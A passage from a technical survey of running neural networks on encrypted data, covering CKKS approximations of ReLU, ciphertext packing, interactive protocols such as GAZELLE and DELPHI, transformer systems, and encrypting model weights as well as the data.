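LoLa's layout also saves memory, which matters for larger networks. Brutzkus and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Their network had 16,268 values in its first hidden layer and would have needed hundreds of gigabytes with one ciphertext per value, as in CryptoNets. LoLa used 12 GB and took 730 seconds per image, 711 of them in the second layer. But the network squared its values only twice, and its accuracy was just 74.1%.

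### Why squaring fails in deep networks

Better accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires a deeper network. A common choice is ResNet-20, which has 19 convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, and a final layer that produces the ten class scores. It also has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and this addition is easy to do in HE.

If squaring replaced ReLU, each convolutional layer would use one level for the weights and one for the square, or 38 levels in all. A levelled scheme would need a very large modulus and ring for that, which would slow every operation. In an exact scheme such as BFV, the modulus t must also be large enough to hold the largest result. Squaring a number doubles its digits, so t needs about twice as many digits for each additional squaring. LoLa's CIFAR-10 network, with only two squarings, already used a t of about 93 bits.

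CKKS controls the scale by rescaling, and bootstrapping restores the levels, but neither keeps the activations within range. After five squarings, 1.5 becomes about 431,000 and 0.5 becomes about 0.0000000002. The weights between the layers can shrink or enlarge the values, but a factor small enough to keep the first value in range would reduce the second to practically zero.

The same effect occurs in training. To adjust an early weight, the training software multiplies together the slopes of the activation functions in the later layers. ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, but the slope of x² is 2x. At x = 10 the slope is 20, so three such layers in a row multiply the adjustment by 8,000. Training then becomes unstable unless something keeps the activations small.

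Designers soon tried polynomials that resemble the usual activation functions more closely. *CryptoDL* (2017) fitted low-degree polynomials to ReLU and two other functions, trained networks with them from the start, and reached 99.52% on MNIST. These polynomials still diverge from the original functions when activations fall outside the fitted range. Networks of this kind, often called HE-friendly, had three to eleven layers, according to 2022 conference slides by Lee, Lee and colleagues.

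### ReLU as a chain of polynomials

Lee, Kang and colleagues at Seoul National University, Samsung and Chosun University were the first to run the standard ResNet-20 under CKKS with bootstrapping, in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (2021). They kept ReLU and approximated it closely enough to use a network that had not been trained with encryption in mind. They improved on this work in the 2022 journal version.

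Their method starts from the identity

ReLU(x) = x · (1 + sign(x)) / 2,

where sign(x) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. That leaves the server with the task of approximating the sign, which jumps at zero. It can do this by applying simple polynomials one after another, each of which pushes its input closer to 1 or −1. The polynomial (3x − x³)/2 shows the idea. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.150, then 0.223, 0.328, 0.475, 0.659, 0.845, 0.966 and, after eight rounds, 0.998. Starting from −0.1, it gives the same numbers with a minus sign. Putting 0.998 into the formula for ReLU gives 0.0999, where the true value is 0.1.

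Lee, Kang and colleagues needed only three polynomials, of degrees 7, 15 and 27, to approximate the sign of x. Each is a minimax polynomial, so its largest error over a chosen range is as small as its degree allows. The first covers inputs from −1 to 1, except for a narrow gap around zero, and the next is fitted to the range of the first one's outputs. The sign is unreliable inside the gap, but this hardly matters because the server multiplies the sign by x, which is tiny there. The chain amounts to one polynomial of degree 7 × 15 × 27 = 2,835, but computing it in three stages takes far fewer multiplications.

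The ReLU still takes at least 13 levels, compared with one for squaring. Its three stages use at least 3, 4 and 5 levels, and the final multiplication by x uses another. The researchers' parameters left only 11 levels for the network after each bootstrapping, so the server had to bootstrap twice per layer, including once in the middle of the ReLU.

The designer also has to know the range of the activations in advance. When Lee, Kang and colleagues ran the network on several images, the largest input to any of the approximated functions was 37.1, so they assumed that no input would exceed 40, even for untested images. If even one slot exceeds the range, the polynomial produces a huge number, the classification fails completely, and the server cannot detect the failure.

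### Convolution by rotation

The first version put each channel of the image in a separate ciphertext. A channel is one layer of the image, such as its red component, or the output of one filter. A channel of 32 by 32 pixels fills 1,024 slots, row after row. To apply a filter of 3 by 3 weights, the server must line up each pixel with its eight neighbours. The neighbour to the right is one slot away and the one below is 32 slots away, so eight rotations produce all the shifted copies. The server multiplies the original and the eight copies by their weights, using a weight of zero wherever a shift has wrapped around the edge of the image, and adds the products. It does this for every input channel and sums the results to get one output channel.

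Some convolutions in ResNet-20 halve the width and height of the image by moving the filter two pixels at a time. The server computes the output at every pixel and then multiplies the unwanted outputs by zero. The remaining values stay in place with gaps between them, and later layers use longer rotations to skip the gaps.

This layout was simple but wasteful, because each ciphertext could hold 32,768 values and held at most 1,024. Bootstrapping a sparsely filled ciphertext takes less time than bootstrapping a full one, but there were so many ciphertexts that one image took 1,149 bootstrapping operations.

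All 1,149 bootstrapping operations had to succeed. CKKS bootstrapping works only if the unknown whole number k described earlier stays within a fixed range. In previous designs, k had about a 2⁻²³ chance of falling outside it, or one in eight million, but that chance applies to each of 2,048 coefficients in each operation. By the formula Lee, Kang and colleagues give, the expected number of failures per image would have been 0.28, so roughly one image in four would have come out wrong. They widened the range until the chance per coefficient was below 2⁻⁴⁰, which leaves about two failures per million images but requires a polynomial of higher degree.

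### Accuracy and running time

Encryption barely changed the network's answers. In the 2021 test, the encrypted network gave the same answer as the original on 74 of 75 images. It classified 90.67% of them correctly, against 89.33% for the original, a difference of one image. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the original scores 91.89%. The 2022 encrypted version reached 92.43%, with a margin of error of 2.65 percentage points, and agreed with the original on 98.43% of images. The small lead over the unencrypted network is therefore due to chance in which images were sampled.

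In 2021, classifying one encrypted image took 14,694 seconds, or about four hours, on a machine with 112 processor cores. Convolution took 34% of the time, ReLU 33% and bootstrapping 30%. Most of the rest was spent computing softmax under encryption, which the researchers added to make it harder for clients to copy the model from its outputs.

By 2022 the time was down to about three hours on the same kind of machine. Where the bootstrapping happens affects the running time, partly because the time for a rotation grows with the square of the number of levels the ciphertext has left. Convolution needs more rotations than anything else in the network, so Lee, Kang and colleagues recommend running it on ciphertexts with few levels left and bootstrapping straight afterwards. Security was still below the usual 128 bits, at 98 bits in the first version and about 112 in the second.

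Better packing brought the largest improvement. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, filled the gaps in each ciphertext with values from other channels. The 16 channels of ResNet-20's first layers hold 16,384 values in total, and later layers hold fewer, so a whole layer fits in one ciphertext and the server can refresh it in one operation. Classifying an image took 38 minutes on a single thread, compared with three hours on 64 threads for the previous system, and security rose to 128 bits.

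The same team ran the 110-layer ResNet-110 after fixing a fault that would have ruined about a quarter of the results in deep networks. CKKS slots hold complex numbers, and noise gives every value a small imaginary part. The polynomials that approximate ReLU are accurate only for real numbers, and over many layers they can magnify the imaginary part until the values grow out of control. The team modified bootstrapping to remove the imaginary part each time it runs.

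Bootstrapping's share of the running time rose as the other steps got faster. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 72.6% for the 38-minute system and 82.3% for a faster one from 2023. The time spent on bootstrapping still fell, from about 4,400 seconds on 112 cores in 2021 to about 1,650 seconds on one thread in the 38-minute system.

### Faster answers or more answers

Since then, researchers have pursued latency and throughput separately. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports that single-image time on ordinary processors fell to 255 seconds in 2023, and that a 2024 design took 331 seconds but needed only 15.1 GB of memory. It also reports that a network of just a few layers took 2,256 seconds per CIFAR-10 image under TFHE, which lacks this kind of packing.

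For large batches, Cheon, Kang and colleagues used a milder form of the CryptoNets approach in *High-Throughput Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. They put the same channel of several images into one ciphertext and different channels into different ciphertexts, which keeps the slots full and lets the server add channels without rotating them. Njungle and colleagues refined this layout and merged partly filled ciphertexts as the images shrink, so that later layers also work on full ones. On a 32-core server, their pipeline took 8.86 seconds per image in batches of 512, or about 76 minutes for the whole batch.

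| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Hardware | Images per run | Whole run | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2021 | 112 cores | 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2022 | 112 cores, 172 GB | 1 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022 | one thread | 1 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Cheon, Kang and colleagues | large server, 370 GB | 512 | 2¼ hours | 15.8 seconds |
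| Njungle and colleagues, 2026 | 32 cores, 99 GB | 512 | 76 minutes | 8.9 seconds |

Njungle and colleagues ran a deeper network, ResNet-34, on encrypted images in batches of 256. It took 28 seconds per image and used 247 GB of memory. Without encryption, ResNet-20 classifies an image in less than a tenth of a second.

Researchers still work on packing because rotations are slow. In *FEnc²*, Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured 4.8 milliseconds for a rotation on a graphics processor (GPU), against 0.15 for a multiplication by an unencrypted number. In Orion, a leading system, rotations, including those inside bootstrapping, took about 70% of the time to classify a single large photograph. Filling a ciphertext with many channels reduces bootstrapping but adds rotations, because the server has to line the channels up before adding them. Ran and colleagues calculate how to cut the pictures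 into blocks to minimise the total number of rotations. As part of this method, they place neighbouring pixels in different ciphertexts, as LoLa did with its 25. With batches as large as memory allowed, their layout made MobileNet, a compact image network, 9.4 times faster than Orion on ordinary processors and 4.6 times faster on GPUs.

GPUs have made much larger networks possible. In *FHE & Cheddar*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2026) report times for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, of 14 seconds with ResNet-18, 41 with MobileNetV2 and 56 with ResNet-50, using a method from their group that optimises convolution and bootstrapping together. Their software also runs a small benchmark network, CNN7, in 22.4 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had set a goal of 25 milliseconds for a programme to develop specialised HE chips,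 and one of the chip designs had an estimated time of 200 milliseconds. The group estimates that bootstrapping used to get 7.9 times faster each year but now gets only 1.8 times faster.

### Keeping the trained network or retraining it

A model owner who approximates ReLU closely can keep the trained weights, which saves time and avoids the need for training data. A company that has licensed a model may not have that data. The drawbacks are that each ReLU approximation uses multiplicative levels and that the owner has to guess the range of the activations.

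Retraining a network with a simple polynomial used to make it much less accurate, but on CIFAR-10, at least, accuracy is no longer a strong argument against retraining. In 2021, Lee, Kang and colleagues gave 77% as the best result for such a network on that dataset under the schemes that pack many numbers into a ciphertext. In the 2022 version of their paper, they cite one with 91.5%, within half a point of their own unencrypted ResNet-20. Designers have learned to keep the activations in range during training, for example by penalising large ones.

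Retraining also has a clear advantage in speed. The ImageNet times that Ahn and colleagues list include two versions of ResNet-18. The ordinary one takes 14.1 seconds, and one retrained with low-degree polynomials in place of ReLU takes 5.4. An owner who has the training data and expects many queries would therefore do better to retrain, provided that the accuracy holds up on the task in question. (Having the client compute ReLU avoids the choice, but then the client has to stay online throughout.)

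Pacifo, a system by Li, He and colleagues, combines retraining with a way to encrypt less of the network. Many companies build an image classifier by fine-tuning a public network for their own task. Pacifo leaves the early layers of a public ResNet-20 unchanged and trains only the later ones. Since anyone can download the early layers, the client runs them without encryption, then encrypts the result and sends it to the server, which runs the remaining layers. These use a substitute for ReLU that takes only two levels, and the researchers train them to imitate the original network's outputs. Inference takes 16.9 seconds, transfers 10.5 MB and keeps 95% to 99% of the original accuracy, depending on the task.

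That time is not comparable with the 38 minutes for a complete ResNet-20, because much of the network runs unencrypted. In a 2018 design by Brutzkus and colleagues, the client did even more of the work. It ran most of AlexNet, an older image network, and the server computed a single encrypted layer in 0.16 seconds, with an accuracy of 81.6% on photographs of 101 kinds of objects. Both designs keep the user's picture and the layers the company trained private. But the client does much of the computation, so neither design helps a user whose device is too slow to run the network.

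## GAZELLE: sharing inference between client and server

If the client helps with the computation, the server needs neither bootstrapping nor a polynomial in place of ReLU. The server computes each linear layer on ciphertexts, computes the nonlinear step jointly with the client, and receives a fresh ciphertext for the next layer. The protocol is interactive, so the client must stay online throughout. The client may also learn something about the model's weights by taking part in the intermediate steps.

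### Early protocols with Paillier encryption

*A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation* (Barni, Orlandi and Piva, 2006) proposed running a network on encrypted inputs with the help of multi-party computation, ten years before CryptoNets. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) dropped the multi-party computation, and *Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008) presented an implementation. The implementation uses a variant of Paillier's scheme, which lets the server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by its own weights. For each neuron, the server computes an encrypted weighted sum and sends it to the client. The client decrypts the sum, applies the sigmoid (a smooth function that maps any number to between 0 and 1), encrypts the result and sends it back.

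Without further protection, the client sees the weighted sum of every hidden neuron. If it submits an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, each first-layer sum equals that neuron's weight for that position. For a network with 60 inputs, the client could read out the whole first layer in 60 queries.

Piva and colleagues therefore blind the sums by having the server flip the sign of each one at random before sending it. The server can undo this because sigmoid(−a) = 1 − sigmoid(a). If the sum is 2, the client may see −2 and return an encryption of 0.119, which the server subtracts from 1 to get an encryption of 0.881. The server also adds fake neurons, whose outputs it ignores, and shuffles the neurons for every query. The client still sees the sizes of the sums, but does not know which neurons they belong to or which neurons are real.

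Adding more fake neurons improves protection but increases the work. One network used 12 hidden neurons to distinguish sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. The client and server exchanged 256 kB per query when the server padded the hidden layer to ten times its real size, and 579 kB at 25 times. The client did more work than the server because encrypting and decrypting take longer than multiplying by weights.

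Joye and Petitcolas (2019), in *PINFER*, object that giving the client raw sums leaks more about the model than necessary, although they grant that fake and shuffled neurons make a network harder to extract. In their protocol, the two parties compare encrypted numbers bit by bit, and each ends up with one random-looking bit. Both bits are needed to tell which number was larger. GAZELLE had applied the same principle to whole activations a year earlier.

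### One layer of GAZELLE

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) combines homomorphic encryption with two tools from multi-party computation, secret sharing and garbled circuits. Secret shares are numbers that each look random but add up to the secret value. A garbled circuit is a scrambled logic circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing any values except the output.

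Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so 93 stands for −7. The client's inputs are 3 and 5. The first neuron has weights 4 and −1, so its sum is 7. The second has weights 1 and −2, so its sum is −7.

1. The client encrypts (3, 5) and sends the ciphertext. The server multiplies it by the weights and gets an encryption of (7, 93).
2. The server picks a random mask, say (58, 21), adds it to the ciphertext and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to (65, 14). The server keeps (42, 79), the numbers that cancel the mask. The two parties now hold shares of the sums, since 65 + 42 = 107, or 7 modulo 100, and 14 + 79 = 93.
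3. The parties feed their shares into a garbled circuit, which adds them, replaces negative results with zero and subtracts a new random mask chosen by the server, say (30, 64). The client learns only the output, (77, 36), and the server keeps (30, 64). These are shares of (7, 0), the correct ReLU outputs.
4. The client encrypts (77, 36) and sends it. The server adds (30, 64) and has an encryption of (7, 0), ready for the next layer.

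To garble the circuit, the server assigns two random labels to each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under every pair of input labels and shuffles the results. The client has one label per wire, so it can decrypt only one entry per gate and cannot tell whether the label it finds means 0 or 1. It gets the labels for its own share through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the server offers both labels and the client takes one without revealing which.

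The ciphertext in the last step is newly encrypted, so it has almost no noise. Juvekar and colleagues call this an interactive form of bootstrapping. Each ciphertext only has to remain decryptable through one linear layer, and the server never multiplies two ciphertexts. GAZELLE can therefore use the BFV scheme with a ring of degree 2,048 and a 60-bit modulus, which makes each ciphertext 32 kB.

GAZELLE uses homomorphic encryption for linear layers and garbled circuits for ReLUs because the two techniques scale differently. A linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, which would make an enormous garbled circuit, while homomorphic encryption requires sending only the inputs and outputs. The ReLUs that follow need just 1,000 small circuits, but they still account for most of the traffic. In GAZELLE's measurements, 1,000 ReLUs required 7.1 MB of communication,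 or about 7 kB each, while a ciphertext takes 16 bytes per slot.

GAZELLE hides the weights, the size of the filters and which layers are convolutions. The client learns how many layers there are and how large each one is, unless the server pads them. As in any such system, the client also gets the network's answers and could use many of them to train a copy.

### Time and traffic per image

Juvekar and colleagues measured GAZELLE on two four-thread cloud machines in the same Amazon data-centre zone. These totals include the garbled circuits that the server can prepare and send before the image arrives:

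| Network | Nonlinear steps | Time per image | Traffic per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets network, MNIST | squaring | 0.03 seconds | 0.5 MB |
| One convolution, MNIST | ReLU | 0.20 seconds | 8 MB |
| Two convolutions, MNIST | ReLU and maximum pooling | 0.81 seconds | 70 MB |
| Larger network, CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 12.9 seconds | 1,236 MB |

CryptoNets took 297.5 seconds and transferred 372 MB for the first of these networks, so GAZELLE was almost 10,000 times faster on a single image. But that network's activation function is squaring, which GAZELLE can compute with a simple exchange of ciphertexts and no garbled circuits. With a full batch of 4,096 images, CryptoNets needs 0.07 seconds and 0.09 MB per image, about twice GAZELLE's time and less than a fifth of its traffic. GAZELLE's advantages are lower latency and the ability to run ordinary networks with ReLU.

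The CIFAR-10 runtime depends heavily on connection speed. At 100 megabits per second, a good home connection, transferring 1,236 MB takes about 100 seconds, nearly eight times as long as the entire computation took inside the data centre. If the server sends the garbled circuits in advance, the remaining 296 MB takes 24 seconds.

### Moving the encrypted work out of the way

In *Delphi*, Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) have the server do the homomorphic part before it receives any input. Take the first neuron from the example, with weights 4 and −1. In advance, the client picks a random mask (20, 61) and sends it encrypted. The server computes the neuron's sum for the mask, which is 19, adds a random number of its own, 50, and returns the result, which the client decrypts to 69. When the real input (3, 5) arrives, the client adds the mask and sends (23, 66) without encryption, since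 the mask hides the input. The server applies its weights, adds 50 and gets 76. The server now holds 76 and the client holds 69, and the difference between these shares is the neuron's sum, 7. A garbled circuit then computes the ReLU.

The online phase therefore involves no homomorphic encryption, and the server can run the linear layers on a GPU at almost normal speed. The conference slides for *DELPHI*, by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, report that GAZELLE took about 82 seconds and 600 MB per image on ResNet-32, a 32-layer relative of ResNet-20. DELPHI's online phase took about 13 seconds and 350 MB. However, DELPHI still does the homomorphic work during preprocessing, using GAZELLE's algorithms, as *SECO* (2024) explains. The parties also have to repeat the preprocessing for every image, because a server that saw two inputs under the same mask could subtract one from the other. The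 split between preprocessing and the online phase therefore suits a client that is idle between occasional queries, but does not help one that sends a steady stream of them.

DELPHI also reduces the number of garbled circuits by replacing some ReLUs with quadratic polynomials. A search program selects which ones to replace while keeping accuracy above a set threshold. Simply removing ReLUs lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but the fastest network the program found lost less than two. With both changes, DELPHI had up to 22 times lower latency than GAZELLE and used about a ninth of the traffic. To get this speed, the owner has to retrain the network, much as with the polynomial networks designed for CKKS.

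In Cheetah, a system from 2022, Huang, Lu and colleagues reduced the homomorphic work by eliminating rotations. They put the numbers in the coefficients of a polynomial instead of in slots. The inputs 3 and 5 become 3 + 5X, and the weights 4 and −1, in reverse order, become −1 + 4X. The product is −3 + 7X + 20X², and its middle coefficient is the dot product, 7, so a single polynomial multiplication does both the multiplying and the adding. A fully homomorphic system would have trouble using this result, because the number it needs is among unwanted ones. Cheetah's server only has to mask the wanted coefficient and send it to the client as a share.

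Cheetah also replaces garbled circuits with comparison protocols based on a newer kind of oblivious transfer that needs much less communication. It ran ResNet-50 on a full-sized photograph in under two and a half minutes over a wide-area connection. This took 2.3 GB of traffic, less than twice what GAZELLE used for a small CIFAR-10 image.

### BOLT and BumbleBee: the same design for transformers

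Transformers are harder to run this way. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, and softmax, normalisation and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are more complicated than checking a sign. Iron (2022) used homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party computation for the rest. BOLT (2024) and BumbleBee (2025) divided the work the same way. According to *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), BOLT contributed two ways of packing matrices, by diagonals and by columns, while BumbleBee reduced traffic with protocols designed for particular activation functions. Fan and colleagues also credit BumbleBee with a matrix multiplication that needs little communication.

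Shares offer a way around multiplying two ciphertexts in attention. If the client holds Q₁ and K₁ and the server holds Q₂ and K₂, the product they need is

(Q₁ + Q₂)(K₁ + K₂) = Q₁K₁ + Q₁K₂ + Q₂K₁ + Q₂K₂.

The client can compute the first term alone, and the server can compute the last. For the two middle terms, the client encrypts its share and the server multiplies it by its own unencrypted share.

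These systems no longer compute nonlinear functions exactly. BOLT and BumbleBee approximate GELU with polynomials, as a CKKS system would. But because the two parties can compare values, they can use different polynomials for different ranges, and simply output 0 or the input x where GELU is practically equal to either. An unusually large activation therefore doesn't require a higher-degree polynomial for all the others.

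BOLT needed about 60 GB of traffic to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, or about 26 GB if it dropped the less important tokens along the way. BumbleBee reduced this to below 10 GB. On a 100-megabit connection, 26 GB takes 35 minutes to transfer and 10 GB takes 13 minutes. Fan and colleagues' fully homomorphic system takes about six minutes of server time on an H100 GPU to process 128 tokens with a model more than 70 times the size of BERT-base.

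### What the client has to put up with

Traffic is only part of the delay, since each message also has to wait for the one before it. If a protocol needs 1,000 round trips in sequence and each takes 50 milliseconds, the parties spend 50 seconds waiting, however fast their machines and however wide the connection. Deeper networks need more rounds, and a language model has to go through all of them again for every token it generates. In *Cachemir*, a fully homomorphic system, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) give this heavy communication and the load on the client as reasons to abandon hybrid protocols. (Some hybrids reduce the communication by bringing in a third party, but then the user has to trust that it does not collude with the server.)

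The model owner also has to trust the client to follow the protocol. In the GAZELLE example, a dishonest client could return an encryption of 78 instead of 77, which would raise the first activation from 7 to 8. If the next layer is the last, each output score then changes by exactly the weight that connects it to that neuron. The client could learn the layer's weights one neuron at a time, much as it could with the unblinded Paillier protocol. Several later systems, including *SIMC 2.0* (2022), keep DELPHI's approach to linear layers but add protection against such clients.

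In 2020, the interactive approach was the better way to classify a single image with an ordinary ReLU network. DELPHI took seconds, while the first run of a standard ResNet-20 under CKKS, a year later, took four hours. GPUs have since removed much of that advantage. Ahn and colleagues' fully homomorphic ResNet-50 takes 56 seconds, less than half of Cheetah's time, although Cheetah ran on ordinary processors. Faster chips do little to speed up an interactive protocol when the network is the bottleneck. The interactive approach still makes sense between two data centres with a fast link, such as a hospital group's and a cloud provider's, especially if the model is of moderate size and its owner cannot retrain it. It is a poor choice for a phone, which would have to exchange gigabytes and stay connected until the answer was ready.

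## Encrypting the model's weights as well as the data

CryptoNets, GAZELLE and most of their successors let the server read the model's weights. This is fine when the company running the server also owns the model. Fan and colleagues run Llama 3 8B this way.

A company that runs its model on a rented server may not want the cloud provider to see the weights, which *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) calls a model provider's core intellectual property. The company can encrypt the weights before uploading them, but the server then has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every layer. Sometimes the model has to run on the customer's own machine instead, for example when a hospital is not allowed to send its scans elsewhere. The model's owner then has to hide the weights from the hospital, but the scans don't need to be encrypted because they stay on the hospital's computer.

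In *Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks* (2018), Jiang, Kim and colleagues were the first to run a neural network under HE with both the data and the weights encrypted. In their design, a model owner uploads encrypted weights to a cloud server, data owners upload encrypted images, and the cloud provider can read neither.

### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

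A layer that processes several inputs together multiplies two matrices, A and B. Each entry of the result comes from multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding the products. But a server can only multiply encrypted numbers that are in the same slot, so it first has to move the numbers in each pair into matching slots.

Jiang and colleagues write a d × d matrix row by row into the d² slots of one ciphertext. They then use the identity

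AB = A₀ ⊙ B₀ + A₁ ⊙ B₁ + … + A_{d−1} ⊙ B_{d−1},

where ⊙ means multiplication slot by slot. To get A₀, the server shifts each row of A to the left, by no places for the top row, one for the next, and so on. To get B₀, it shifts the columns of B upwards in the same way. Numbers that fall off one end return at the other. Each further A is the previous one with every row shifted left by one more place, and each further B is the previous one with every column shifted up by one.

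With rows and columns counted from 0 and indices taken modulo d, the slot for row i and column j of A_k holds the entry of A in row i and column i + j + k. The same slot of B_k holds the entry of B in row i + j + k and column j. As k runs from 0 to d − 1, the shared index i + j + k takes each value once, so the products in that slot add up to the entry of AB in row i and column j.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The two ciphertexts hold (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8).

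| k | A_k | B_k | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (5, 8, 7, 6) | (5, 16, 28, 18) |
| 1 | (2, 1, 3, 4) | (7, 6, 5, 8) | (14, 6, 15, 32) |
| Sum | | | (19, 22, 43, 50) |

The product AB does have the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The shifts require most of the computation because a rotation moves every slot in the ciphertext. To swap only the 3 and the 4, the server combines three copies of (1, 2, 3, 4). It multiplies the first by (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves (1, 2, 0, 0). It rotates the second one place to the left and keeps only the 4, then rotates the third one place to the right and keeps only the 3. The sum is (1, 2, 4, 3). The full 2 × 2 product takes six rotations: two for A₀, one for B₀, two for A₁ and one for B₁.

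For larger d × d matrices, the method takes about 6d rotations. The baby-step giant-step trick reduces this to about 3d + 5√d, so multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices takes about 232 rotations and 64 ciphertext multiplications. The server would need on the order of d² rotations, or about 4,000, if it applied the diagonal method to each column of B in turn.

Multiplying two encrypted 64 × 64 matrices took 9.21 seconds on a four-core laptop. The ciphertext multiplications took 1.16 seconds, and nearly all the rest went into shifting rows and columns. The model owner can save some of that time by preparing the shifted copies of the weight matrix before encrypting them. The remaining shifts take about 80 ciphertext rotations, but the server has to store 64 ciphertexts for the weight matrix instead of one.

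### An encrypted network on encrypted images

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a network like that of CryptoNets. It has a convolution with four filters of 7 by 7 weights, a layer of 64 neurons and a final layer of ten, with squaring between the layers. The network has about 17,000 weights, which would take up about 50 kB unencrypted at the precision they used. The encrypted model is 166 MB, partly because it includes the shifted copies and partly because each filter weight fills a whole ciphertext. The owner needs 12 seconds to encrypt it but only has to do so once.

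The data owner sends 64 images in 49 ciphertexts totaling 17.4 MB, with one ciphertext for each cell of the filter window, much as LoLa does with its 25. The server classified all 64 images in 28.59 seconds on the same laptop, or 0.45 seconds per image. The 64-neuron layer took 20.79 seconds, the convolution 5.68 and the final layer 1.97. Accuracy was 98.1%, the same as without encryption.

A data owner with a single image would still wait 28.59 seconds. The parameters also provided only 80-bit security, which Jiang and colleagues chose to match the published CryptoNets figures. At 128-bit security, the usual level today, the same computation would need a larger ring and take longer.

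### Why known weights take less work

Multiplying a CKKS ciphertext (u, v), which decrypts to u + vs, by a known weight takes two polynomial products, one for u and one for v. Multiplying it by a second ciphertext (u′, v′) takes four:

(u + vs)(u′ + v′s) = uu′ + (uv′ + vu′)s + vv′s².

The server then has to remove the s² term by key switching, which takes longer than the four products. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that key switching and managing the modulus often account for most of the computation on such ciphertexts. A server that knows the weights can also skip any that are zero and merge neighbouring linear layers, as CryptoNets does, but it can do neither when the weights are encrypted.

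*Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on large matrices. Each ciphertext is a pair, and the method puts the first halves of a stack of ciphertexts into one ordinary matrix of numbers and the second halves into another. If the server knows the weights, it multiplies each matrix by the weight matrix, using the same highly tuned software as for unencrypted data. If the weights are encrypted too, it needs four matrix products, three transposes of encrypted matrices and a key switch for every column of the result.

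Encrypting the weights as well as the data makes large matrix products roughly six or seven times slower. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which match the width of LLaMA-7B, took 6.8 seconds on one processor thread with one matrix encrypted and 41.2 seconds with both. Precision also fell from 13.4 bits to 9.1, though Bae and colleagues say other parameters would have narrowed that gap. For matrices four times as wide, the times were about 240 seconds (including conversions between ciphertext formats) and 1,710 seconds.

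### Whose key?

In an ordinary HE scheme, the server can only multiply two ciphertexts if they are encrypted under the same key. This is a problem when the data and the weights have different owners, because whichever owner holds the secret key can decrypt the other's ciphertexts if it gets a copy of them. Jiang and colleagues give the key to a separate authority, which decrypts the scores and sends them to the data owner. But the authority sees every result, and if it colluded with the cloud provider, the two could read the images and the weights as well.

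Multi-party homomorphic encryption avoids this by splitting the secret key so that no party can decrypt alone. Suppose one party holds (1, 4) and another holds (2, 1). These shares add up to (3, 5), the key of the toy scheme. Both parties can encrypt under a joint public key. To decrypt the earlier ciphertext with the list (410, 87) and b = 835, the first party multiplies the list by its share and gets 758, and the second gets 907. Subtracting both from 835 leaves 194 modulo 1,024, which rounds to the message 3. In practice, each party adds a small error to its number before sending it, because the exact number would reveal an equation in its share of the key.

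*POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to let a group such as several hospitals train a network together. The weights stay encrypted under the joint key throughout training. Each party multiplies them by its own unencrypted data and sends back encrypted corrections. When ciphertexts run out of levels, the parties refresh them together in one round of messages. This takes much less computation than ordinary CKKS bootstrapping, but every party has to be online.

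To use the trained model, a user encrypts a query under the joint public key, and any party runs the network on it. All the parties then convert the result into a ciphertext under the user's own key, without decrypting it. The user gets the answer but not the weights, and the parties see neither the query nor the answer. This holds even if all but one of the parties pool what they know, provided they follow the protocol.

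With ten parties, POSEIDON took 88 minutes to train a small three-layer network on MNIST and 0.38 seconds to make a prediction. Accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training on the combined data. The parties' servers were on a fast local network with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds, so hospitals in different cities would wait longer for each refresh.

The same scheme can hide a model from the person running it. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) points out that a user can download POSEIDON's encrypted model and run it locally. The first layer then multiplies encrypted weights by unencrypted data, but its outputs are encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply two ciphertexts. The user still needs the key holders to convert the result, and a dishonest user could send them an encrypted weight instead. POSEIDON's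 security claim doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes everyone follows the protocol.

### Language models

Encrypting all the weights of a large language model would take a lot of memory. In the scheme of Jiang and colleagues, a 64 × 64 matrix fills a ciphertext of 172 kB, or about 43 bytes per weight. At that rate, the eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B would take up about 340 GB, compared with 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format. Storing shifted copies of the encrypted weights would multiply this many times over.

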